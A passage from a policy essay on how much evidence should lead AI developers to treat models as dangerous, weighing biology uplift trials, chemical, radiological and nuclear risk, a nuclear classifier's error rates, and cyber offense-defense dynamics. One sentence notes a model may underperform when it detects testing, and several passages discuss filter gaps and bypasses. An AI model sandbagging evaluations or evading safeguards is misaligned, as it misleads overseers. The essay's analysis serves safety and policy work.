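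The reply works only if companies publish the inputs as well as the total. Even then, the total won't be accurate enough to decide every case. Jackson and colleagues argue that, for choosing between safeguards, it may matter more that different models rank the options in the same order than that they agree on the amount of harm. In the cyber estimates, verified access leaves $0.32 billion of added harm and safety filters leave $39.3 billion. The estimate for verified access would have to be more than 100 times too low for filters to be better, but only about three times too low for verified access to exceed the $1 billion limit. A regulator could reasonably prefer verified access to filters based on these estimates, but should ask for an audit before accepting that verified access keeps the harm below the limit.

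## Biology: how likely and how large the harm of a miss is

A low bar in biology makes sense only if missing a dangerous model would add a lot of expected harm. Nobody can measure that harm directly, but researchers have tested one part of it, whether a chatbot helps beginners do laboratory work.

### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. A random half could use the internet and the leading large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The others had only the internet. Everyone worked for eight weeks without instruction in a fully equipped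 laboratory, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that gene therapies use as a carrier.

Three of the tasks formed the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

These numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

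A trial this weak should change beliefs only a little. Suppose a company initially saw a 10% chance that the models doubled a beginner's odds. The trial would miss a doubling 64% of the time, and would show no significant difference about 95% of the time if the models had no effect. By Bayes' rule, finding no significant difference lowers the 10% to about 7%. If the company had instead seen a 10% chance of a tripling, the same finding would lower it to about 3%. If either effect counted as dangerous, a company that designates models when the chance of danger exceeds 1% would still designate these.

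The AI group did make more progress. It had the higher success rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, and 68.8% of it succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. It suggests that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have lowered a beginner's chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. Multiplying 1.4 across tasks would overstate the gain, because the same analysis estimates that AI made success on the whole core sequence only 1.3 times as likely.

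### What the trial says about newer models

The participants used models from the summer of 2025, and many used them badly. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Participants who used the models more were no better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

Researchers at SecureBio and the think tank RAND later read the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, reports that the models had often given bad advice on a step of DNA assembly that needs no manual skill. The original figures had made a lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle, because 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who ordered materials seemed to have chosen correctly, but only 12 succeeded. Their notebooks showed that only 29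 had used the right pieces of DNA with the right method.

Of those 29 people, 12 (41%) assembled the DNA. If all 60 had started correctly and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have done so. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who spotted bad advice may also have been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. A new trial could therefore find more uplift, but in November 2026 they still described trials with more advanced models as future work.

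Anthropic has run smaller trials with newer models, and the results have not risen steadily from one model to the next. Anterola and colleagues report that people's written protocols scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small, the figures lack confidence intervals, and a model may perform below its ability if it detects that it is being tested.

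The best evidence describes models that are more than a year old. It gives good reason to doubt that those models gave beginners a virologist's skills, but it is weak evidence that current models can't.

### Why better information may not be enough

Better information can raise an attack's overall chance of success only so far, because the chances of success at each step multiply. Suppose an attack has four steps, and a beginner has a 20% chance at each of the two that depend on information and a 10% chance at each of the two that depend on materials and manual skill.

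Without AI: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500

With perfect information: 1 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1 in 100

Anterola and colleagues argue that large gains in planning may hardly change the chance of an attack succeeding, because the physical steps keep that chance at or below 1% however good the model's advice becomes.

But in this example the model makes success 25 times as likely, so expected harm is also 25 times as high. A low ceiling limits how often attacks succeed, but it doesn't guarantee that uplift is small. Uplift is small only if attackers could already manage the steps that depend on information. If a beginner already had an 80% chance at each of those steps, perfect information would make success only 1.6 times as likely.

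Alternative routes also weaken the reassurance. If an attacker can complete one of the physical steps in three independent ways, each with a 10% chance, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. This makes the whole attack about 2.7 times as likely to succeed as it would be with one route. An analyst who considers only one route will underestimate the danger, and a model could increase the danger just by suggesting a route the attacker had not thought of.

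People also disagree about how hard the physical steps are. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that beginners can learn basic techniques within weeks, even without supervision, whereas learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. They think the simplest forms of misuse need only the basic skills. The trial is a reason for caution, because only 9 of 153 people completed the core sequence in eight weeks, even with unlimited attempts and free materials. An attacker would also have to obtain the materials and set up a laboratory, which the participants did not have to do.

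Machines may remove some of the need for manual skill. NTI expects remote automated laboratories to reduce the need for years of training. In one experiment in *ABC-Bench* (2026), an OpenAI model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA. If such services become widely available, better information will be enough to complete some steps that now require manual skill, and the maximum harm from a missed capability will rise.

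### What each kind of evidence can prove

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks the evidence from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical arguments | That a danger deserves investigation | They rarely convince a sceptic |
| Tests of the model alone | What the model cannot do, and how models compare | A high score does not establish that a person could use the answers |
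| Laboratory trials with people | Whether the model's help leads to success at the bench | They cost millions of dollars, and new models soon make them out of date |
| Actual attacks or near misses | That people really do misuse models | They come too late, and investigators may not be able to tell whether AI made the difference |

Models do far better on written tests than the laboratory trial would suggest. On the Virology Capabilities Test, OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (Hindustan Times) reports that experts averaged 22% on the same test, beginners using AI scored 28%, and the latest models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. Newer models probably explain some of the gap between beginners using AI and models working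 alone, but some of it is likely knowledge that beginners failed to draw out or did not trust.

The size of the uplift also depends on the task. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, cites a study in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. Participants did the tasks entirely on a computer, without handling samples.

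Harder written tests are closer to laboratory work. For *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collected 149 changes that scientists had made to published procedures during real experiments, and asked models to make the same changes. Claude Opus 5 did best with 59.2%, and no other model scored above 47.1%. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks that use raw experimental data, because charts chosen for published papers may leave out the ambiguity of everyday work. A poor score on such tests is more reassuring than a poor score on a quiz, provided the testers have tried hard to draw out the model's best performance.

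The blog Planned Obsolescence points out that even after a successful laboratory trial, sceptics could object that the virus was too easy to make or the laboratory too well equipped. It proposes a trial in which beginners get $50,000 and a basic, garage-style laboratory, and must do everything themselves, including buying the equipment, to produce a relatively harmless virus. That would be much more convincing, but it would take too long for a company deciding whether to release a model next month.

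SecureBio suggests a cheaper way to keep trial results up to date. Researchers would identify the mistakes that made participants fail, then write tests to check whether newer models still make them. The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues is a first step towards this. A company could use such tests to learn when an old negative result no longer applies, but not how many more beginners would now succeed.

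### Past pandemics and past attacks

The 1918 influenza pandemic killed about 50 million people, by a common estimate. The World Health Organization estimated that COVID-19 caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The International Monetary Fund projected in early 2022 that the pandemic would cost the world economy $13.8 trillion by 2024.

Deliberate attacks by small groups have done far less harm. In 1984, a religious cult in Oregon made 751 people ill by contaminating salad bars, but nobody died. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried several times in the 1990s to spread biological agents and is not known to have killed anyone with them, though it later killed people with nerve gas. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States.

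Anterola and colleagues put the rate of successful sophisticated biological attacks in the modern era at effectively zero, but that doesn't rule out a risk large enough to matter. No deliberate biological attack has killed 100,000 people in the past 50 years. Even if the chance of one had been a constant 6% a year, there would have been about a 1 in 20 chance of no such attack in 50 years. The record is therefore too short to distinguish a yearly risk of 0.1% from one of 1%, and it is even weaker evidence about how a new technology might change the risk.

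Some of these attackers failed because they lacked skill, which a model might supply, and others because they chose agents that do not spread from person to person. A future attack could kill about as many people as past attacks did or about as many as a pandemic, depending mainly on whether a small group could produce and release an agent that spreads. The historical record contains no such success from which to estimate the chance.

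### What forecasters expect

Because there are so few attacks to count, the main estimates come from expert judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 people with strong forecasting records how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks.

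| Assumption | Median expert's estimate of the yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with stronger safeguards on models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Most of the experts did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, their answers would put the risk at 1.5% already. Another 77 forecasters, surveyed later that year about the laboratory trial, gave a median risk of only 0.3%, even though they were also asked to count outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion. The comparison is rough because the panels differed, but the first group may have read too much into a written test.

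The second panel also made mistakes. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the panel's median forecast of the AI group's success rate in the trial was 27%, but only 5.2% succeeded. Virologists overestimated most, with a median forecast of 40%. After seeing the results, the panel lowered its estimate of the outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.2%. So experts underestimated how fast models would improve on written tests and overestimated how much that would help beginners in a laboratory.

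These forecasts can replace the invented figure of $50 billion for the harm that safeguards would avert in biology. In the table, safeguards reduce the yearly risk by 0.85 percentage points, so they avert $8.5 billion a year if an epidemic costs $1 trillion. If the safeguards cost $0.5 billion, the break-even probability is about 6% instead of 1%, and about 0.4% for an epidemic as costly as COVID-19.

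Both figures are probably too low for a single company's decision. A company cannot make DNA suppliers screen their orders, and attackers may be able to use another company's model. The assumption that half of non-experts could make influenza also goes far beyond what the trial showed. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters about a less extreme case, a hypothetical new trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded. Their median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If each outbreak costs $1 trillion and safeguards removed that whole increase, they would avert an expected $4 billion in losses a year, and the bar would be 12.5%.

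The forecasters disagreed widely around these medians. Before the panel saw the trial results, a quarter of its members put the yearly outbreak risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. Suppose a dangerous model would double the risk and an outbreak would cost $1 trillion. At the lower figure, the model would add $50 million of expected harm a year, which is less than the safeguards cost, so designating it would not be worthwhile even if it were certain to be dangerous. At the higher figure, it would add $10 billion, and the bar would be 5%. The range narrowed considerably after the forecasters saw the results and each other's answers. Still, someone who thinks a very low bar in biology is obviously right is accepting the more worried forecasters' estimates or assuming an epidemic would cost much more than $1 trillion.

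Forecasters predicted that only 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030. But they badly underestimated progress on written tests, so these predictions are weak evidence against a larger jump.

### What false alarms cost biologists

Even if few people have a lawful need for the riskiest knowledge, many more do work that looks similar to the work that requires it. Jia and colleagues note that American universities and colleges awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that hundreds of thousands of people routinely do laboratory work in their jobs or studies. About 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition to engineer biological systems.

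Much of this work uses the skills that testers treat as warning signs. The trial's participants were learning to make a virus that carries genes into cells, as gene therapy developers routinely do. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design viruses that kill bacteria, and 16 of the 285 designs they tested worked. As Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary* explains, such viruses could help treat infections that are otherwise hard to cure, although nobody has yet shown that these ones are safe and effective. A filter that blocks all help with designing or producing viruses would obstruct both kinds of research.

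Safeguards on other models besides Claude Fable 5 also interfere with biology questions. SecureBio finds that some newer models score lower on its biology tests than older models from the same developer because the newer models refuse to answer. Those tests include laboratory troubleshooting, so a vaccine researcher with a similar problem could get the same refusal.

If 500,000 biologists each lose an hour a week to refusals, and their time is worth $50 an hour, safeguards cost roughly $1.25 billion a year, two and a half times the invented figure. Delayed treatments would add to this. If restrictions delay a drug that saves 1,000 lives a year by one month, about 83 more people die, a loss of roughly $0.8 billion at $10 million a life. With safeguards that cost $1.25 billion and avert $8.5 billion of harm, the bar in biology would be about 15%, much higher than 1% but well below the 40% in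 the cyber example.

The claim that there are few legitimate users therefore holds only for detailed help with the most dangerous pathogens. Broad filters on virology, toxicology or molecular design affect a large part of biomedical research. Designating a model on limited evidence is easier to justify when the resulting safeguards are narrow, so a company that can build only a broad filter should require more evidence first.

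Some biologists may avoid these problems through verified access. The United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind plans to give the lab trusted access to its leading Gemini models, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Elsewhere, according to SecureBio, companies decide for themselves whom to restrict, and some release their models openly. SecureBio wants a national standard that keeps advanced biological capabilities from unverified users by default. Such a standard would probably help established institutes most, since students, amateurs and small companies may find it harder to prove they have a good reason to ask.

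## Whether chemical, radiological and nuclear risks belong with biology

Laws and safety frameworks often group biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones, as CBRN. But much of the argument for a low bar in biology depends on pathogens being able to spread from person to person. None of the other three spreads this way, so a company needs separate reasons to apply the same bar to them.

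| Weapon | Worst plausible death toll | Spreads by itself | Material needed | Who controls the material | Lawful users with similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Millions | Yes, if contagious | A pathogen, or DNA to make one | Laboratories and DNA suppliers, with uneven checks | Hundreds of thousands in research and medicine |
| Chemical | Thousands from a state's attack, far fewer from any private group so far | No | Ingredients that often have industrial uses | Companies, under national rules and a treaty with inspectors | Millions in industry, farming, medicine and teaching |
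| Radiological | Usually few | No, though wind and people carry contamination | A strong radioactive source | Hospitals and firms with licences | Medical, industrial and safety staff |
| Nuclear | Hundreds of thousands from one bomb in a city | No, apart from fallout | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | Almost entirely governments | Many in energy and policy, very few of whom need weapon designs |

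### Chemical weapons

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose biological attacks failed, did much more harm with the nerve agent sarin. It killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed at least 13 and sent about 5,000 others to hospital. The cult had trained chemists, ample money and its own production plant. Even so, the Tokyo attack killed far fewer people than the threshold of 50 in OpenAI's governance framework. It probably meets California's definition of a catastrophe, which also counts serious injuries.

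States have killed many more people with chemical weapons. In 1988, Iraqi aircraft killed thousands in the Kurdish town of Halabja. That many deaths meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but causing them required an air force.

Aum needed expert chemists, and an AI model might replace some of them, which would let more groups attempt chemical attacks. But Aum had experts, money and a factory, and its two main attacks still killed only about 20 people, so expertise was not the only thing limiting the damage. The cult also succeeded with chemistry after failing with biology, which suggests that chemical attacks are more likely to work than biological ones, but are much less destructive when they do.

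How often attacks happen therefore matters more in chemistry than in biology. Suppose an attack kills 1,000 people, about 75 times as many as the Tokyo attack, and each death is valued at $10 million, for a total loss of $10 billion. If broad chemistry filters cost $1.25 billion a year, the same as the earlier estimate for biology, they would have to prevent one such attack every eight years to pay for themselves, even if the model were certainly dangerous. No private group has carried out a chemical attack on that scale. A narrow filter that cost $50 million a year and prevented one such attack every 20 years if the model were dangerous would pay for itself at a 10% chance of danger.

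In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic gave another reason for ranking chemical weapons lower. It thinks attackers would need many smaller attacks to cause a catastrophe, which would give the authorities chances to detect them. A company that wrongly cleared a model might therefore get a warning that it would not get in biology. This weakens the argument for acting on chemical risks before there is any evidence of misuse.

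False alarms also do a lot of harm in chemistry. The American chemical industry alone employs more than half a million people, and farmers, doctors, poison-control staff and students all ask about toxic substances. Legitimate research can also overlap with weapons work, since sarin came out of German research on pesticides. Verified access covers only a small part of these people. In February 2026, Anthropic allowed one large life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions from its filters, and a few hundred other users had them, not counting government staff on classified networks.

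### Testing chemistry with biology

Anthropic, like OpenAI, judges chemical and biological risks mainly from biology tests, even though the two fields differ this much. Its February report has a table of results for "chemical and biological weapons capabilities", but the specialised tests in it cover biological weapons, virology and laboratory biology. It also pays outside hackers to find ways round its filters, and the eight forbidden questions it gives them are all biological. According to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the newest automated test for Anthropic's upper threshold requires a model to design RNA sequences.

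A biology test may be a reasonable guide to chemistry if models improve at both together. But a model could become dangerous in chemistry first, because a chemical attack does not require anyone to keep an organism alive. A company relying on the biology test would then miss the danger even if it followed its own rules correctly. Once a model reaches the biology threshold, chemists face restrictions based on evidence that mostly concerns viruses.

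The safeguards may also fit chemistry badly. Anthropic expects an attacker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, because biological weapons take a long time to make. It therefore worries more about ways around its filters that keep working across many questions than about those that work only briefly. If some chemical attacks take less time and advice, a brief failure of the filters would matter more for chemistry.

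### Radiological weapons

A radiological weapon, or dirty bomb, scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Nobody has carried out a successful attack with one, so the best guide to its effects is a 1987 accident in Goiânia, Brazil, where scavengers broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine and passed the glowing material around. Four people died and about 250 had contamination on or in their bodies. The authorities checked more than 100,000 people and demolished several houses.

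A radiological attack in a business district might kill few people but close the area for months. Under the California and New York laws, a model's help with such an attack would count as a catastrophic risk if the property damage exceeded $1 billion, even if nobody died. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the damage would have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Whether radiological risk belongs with biology therefore depends partly on how a regulator compares lost property with lost lives.

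Most of the harm from a radiological attack is reversible, though expensive to reverse, because workers can remove contaminated soil and owners can return. The main obstacle for an attacker is obtaining a strong radioactive source, and better advice does little to help with that. Locking up old hospital equipment that contains such sources would probably prevent more attacks than restricting a chatbot.

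### Nuclear weapons and fissile material

A nuclear bomb in a city could kill hundreds of thousands of people, so severity alone would justify a very low bar for treating an AI capability as dangerous. But few private groups could build a bomb, because they would need fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium), which is made in large, specialised plants. Governments own or license these plants and guard the material, and international inspectors check civilian stocks in most countries.

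The secrecy of weapon designs is a weaker barrier. In 1964, the US weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no access to classified information to design a nuclear weapon, and they produced a credible design within three years. This suggests that well-trained people could get past the design stage long before AI, but the physicists had doctorates, so it doesn't show that a beginner could do the same. OpenAI lists both kinds of barrier, saying that an attacker needs extensive, classified expertise as well as fissile material and specialised equipment.

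An example with invented numbers shows how much access to fissile material matters. Suppose a private group has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting enough of it and a 1 in 10 chance of then building a working bomb. A model that gave the group perfect information would make the second step certain, raising the overall chance from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000. If the explosion caused $1 trillion of harm, the model would add $9 million of expected harm per attempt. In the earlier biology example, perfect information raised the chance of success from 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 100. If a successful attack also caused $1 trillion of harm, the model would add $9.6 billion per attempt, about a thousand times as much.

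A model might help a government that already has the material for a weapon, or can make it, to solve engineering problems or hide the work. OpenAI's definition of the nuclear danger includes speeding up a weapon's development "while remaining undetected". But a government also has its own scientists and, if determined, might steal a model or train one, so safeguards on a public chatbot would prevent less of the harm.

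### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

A company can test a model on virology by hiring virologists to write and mark the questions. For nuclear weapons, the people who know the right answers mostly work for governments and cannot share them. Under American law, information about designing these weapons counts as secret from the moment someone creates it, even outside government. Without the answers, a tester cannot tell a correct design from a convincing but wrong one, so the result would hardly change the tester's estimate of how likely the model is to be dangerous.

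OpenAI accepts that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It lists nuclear and radiological risk for further research, and has said it would consult the US government about stronger safeguards if a model became dangerous. One of its conditions for tracking a capability closely is that testers can measure it, and nuclear risk probably fails that condition. OpenAI has taken the opposite approach to biology, where it has designated models as potentially dangerous because it could not rule the danger out. The difference is defensible if fissile material is as hard to get as it seems, but the lack of a good test does not by itself justify less precaution.

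From April 2024 Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, whose staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes the filter that resulted from this work but gives no findings on how much help the models could provide, so the public has to trust both organisations' judgement of how likely the danger is. An agency could reduce this problem by publishing its conclusion and level of confidence while keeping the tests secret, but outsiders still couldn't check whether it had asked the right questions.

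### The nuclear classifier

The filter is a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones. NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs it could share, and Anthropic used the list to build the classifier and write artificial test conversations. NNSA then checked the results. Neither side had to share secrets or real users' chats.

In the test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful conversations and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of all its labels were correct. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts. Because every error was a miss, the two percentages imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful. If there were about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier with a true false-alarm rate of almost 4% could still have labelled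 all 80 correctly by chance.

Even a much lower false-positive rate would produce many false alarms, because real attempts are rare. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 nuclear conversations is a genuine attempt to get help with a weapon, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million conversations, it would catch about 95 of the 100 genuine attempts and flag about 10,000 harmless conversations. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) also points out that a legitimate researcher and a would-be bomb maker can be hard to tell apart.

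When Anthropic tried the classifier on part of its real traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. Another automated step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly labelled these as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately harmful prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. These results are better evidence than the artificial test, although Anthropic published no error rates for real use.

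Anthropic introduced this safeguard without finding that any model was dangerous. That makes sense if the classifier only flags conversations for review, because users then lose very little. If the classifier costs $1 million a year and would avert $100 million of expected harm from a dangerous model, it breaks even at a 1% probability that the model is dangerous. That is as low as in the biology example, even though the expected harm is far smaller. People with a real need for weapons information also lose little, since Anthropic offers models without the usual chemical and biological filters to staff with security clearances on classified government networks.

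### Reasons to keep the group together

In 2024, Anthropic planned one set of safeguards for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons: checks on who gets access, filters on questions and answers, later review of conversations, and a quick response when someone finds a way round the filters. Most of these safeguards work the same way for any subject, so adding chemistry to a system built for biology takes much less work than building a new one. But sharing the system does not reduce the harm to a chemist whose question the filter blocks.

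A system shared across risk areas can also fail in all of them at once. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in filtering. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August 2026, in the chemical and biological part of its risk report.

A single category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks is simpler for regulators and leaves fewer gaps. Toxins such as ricin are poisons that come from living things, and the international treaties on chemical and biological weapons both cover them. A company with separate chemical and biological rules would have to decide which apply to toxins. California's law and the EU Code of Practice avoid this problem by naming all four kinds of weapon together.

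The same people may also want more than one of these kinds of weapon. Aum Shinrikyo pursued biological and chemical weapons and looked for uranium in Australia, and Iraq had chemical, biological and nuclear programmes in the 1980s. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help state programmes with moderate resources to develop CBRN weapons. More than 100 specialists met in California in April 2026 to consider how AI affects both nuclear and biological weapons, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*. These are good reasons to investigate the four risks together, but they don't show that missing a dangerous capability would do equal harm in each.

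Developers have drawn the boundary in different places. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework had one CBRN threshold, based on how much severe harm a model would be expected to add. Such a threshold can treat the four kinds of weapon differently if the company estimates the harm from each. Anthropic's current thresholds name only chemical and biological weapons, and the upper one concerns weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Chemical weapons don't spread by themselves, so they seem unlikely to do that much damage, and the word "chemical" adds little to this threshold.

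### Which precautions carry over

The case for designating models on weak evidence applies only partly to chemistry. Chemical weapons can kill many people and leave defenders little time to react, but each attack is limited in scale, and chemistry has a very large number of legitimate users. A company could reasonably keep chemistry under the same filters as biology if it restricted only detailed help with weapons. Before blocking toxicology in general, it should have stronger evidence, including tests of models' abilities in chemistry.

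Records of misuse do not yet suggest that chemistry needs more caution. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) covers seven areas in which the company stopped harmful activity between December 2025 and August 2026. These include biological misuse and conventional weapons but not chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The report describes only the most notable cases, so it may omit chemical, radiological or nuclear attempts.

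For radiological and nuclear weapons, cheap monitoring is easier to justify than designation. A company cannot run the decisive tests, so if it designated every model whose nuclear danger it could not rule out, it would have to designate them all. Government testers should decide when monitoring is no longer enough. The most important sign would be a model that helps people produce fissile material or get past the controls on it, which would matter much more than a better explanation of bomb physics.

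## Cyber: whether attackers or defenders gain more

The main reason to require stronger evidence in cyber than in biology is that the skill a model needs to attack computer systems also helps people protect them. But defenders benefit only if they fix a weakness before someone attacks it, and in 2026 they found weaknesses much faster than they fixed them.

### Why attack and repair begin the same way

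Attackers and defenders both look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws in a program that let an outsider do something the owner never intended. An attacker who finds one writes code that takes advantage of it (an exploit) and runs that code against a machine that still has the flaw. A defender has to confirm that the flaw is real, fix the program, release the fix (a patch) and get users to install it. This takes longer and involves more people, but an installed patch protects a machine from everyone who knows about the flaw.

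The same model can help attackers or defenders. Fernholz, in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, describes an engineer with a hobbyist's interest in security who used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to examine code in which he had once found a flaw. Within two hours he had found another, severe enough to let attackers take over servers running Ubuntu. He reported it, and the software's maintainers issued a patch. An attacker who used the model to find the flaw first could have kept it secret.

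A patch protects only people who install it, and it shows attackers where the flaw was. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, at about $2,000 each. In December 2025, attackers began using a severe flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, within hours of its disclosure. The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2025) reports 77,664 vulnerable internet addresses on 5 December and 28,964 two days later. Despite this quick response, more than a third of those systems were still vulnerable while attacks were under way.

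### How the balance changes as both sides find more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both get better at finding flaws. Their model concerns zero days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a system has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, each at random. The expected number of zero days is

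A × (N − D) / N.

The fraction is the share of flaws the defender has missed. The table shows the result for a system with 100 flaws when both sides find the same number.

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Zero days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 30 | 70% | 21 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 70 | 30% | 21 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides find few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so better tools give the attacker more zero days. Once each side finds more than half, the defender already knows about most of the flaws the attacker discovers, and further improvement helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe concluded that automated tools would eventually favour defence if the tools found a large majority of flaws faster than programmers added new ones. They thought the short-term effect could go either way.

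A head start makes a large difference in this model. If attackers find 20 flaws and defenders find 60, the attackers have 8 zero days. If attackers find 60 and defenders find 20, the attackers have 48.

In the model, the flaws one side finds have no bearing on which flaws the other finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe showed that defenders do better if the two sides tend to find the same flaws. They thought automated tools might cause this overlap, and that now seems to be happening. As models improve, Anthropic is seeing more cases of separate finders discovering the same flaw, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026).

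The model also treats every flaw the defender finds as harmless. If defenders fix only a share f of the flaws they find, the attacker is left with

A × (1 − f × D/N)

usable flaws. When both sides find the same number, this total keeps growing until each has found N/(2f). If f is below one half, that is more flaws than the system contains, so the balance never turns in the defender's favour. With f at 12%, both sides could find all 100 flaws and the attacker could still use 88 of them.

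In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok (2023) argues more generally that new technologies seldom shift the balance between attack and defence. Even if that is true over decades, a company deciding whether to release a model has to consider the months before defenders catch up.

### Project Glasswing

The largest test of defensive value so far is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in April 2026. It gave Mythos Preview, a model not available to the public, to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic and these organisations found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

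Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which often rely on volunteers. By 22 May it had found 23,019 possible flaws. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 that the model had rated high or critical in severity. They confirmed that 91% were real, but that only 62% were high or critical.

These percentages may overstate the model's accuracy, because the flaws sent for review were probably not a random sample. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that of eight published flaws that the model rated critical, only one kept that rating after review. The model could read the source code but could not tell how people had set up the software, and one supposedly critical flaw required a privileged password that few attackers would have. Later results for curl, a widely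 used data-transfer tool, were worse. Its maintainer assessed 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Mistaken reports take time that maintainers need to fix real flaws.

The number of fixes is a better measure of protection than the number of discoveries, but Anthropic's own counts of fixes disagree.

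| Date in 2026 | Open-source flaws counted | Confirmed fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 reported to maintainers | 97 (6%) |
| 2 November | 5,276 on Anthropic's public ledger, without duplicates and withdrawals | 217 (4%) |
| 30 November | 5,087 in 680 projects | 629 (12%) |

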